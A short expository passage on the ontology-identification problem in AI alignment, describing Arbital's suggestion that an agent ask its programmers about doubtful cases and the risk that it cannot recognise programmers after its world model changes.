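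The agent could ask its programmers about each doubtful case. Arbital recommends this over averaging the possible answers, but warns that "programmer" is also a concept in the agent's old model. An agent that had learned to recognise programmers as arrangements of carbon atoms might be unable to identify them once its model described the world as quantum fields.
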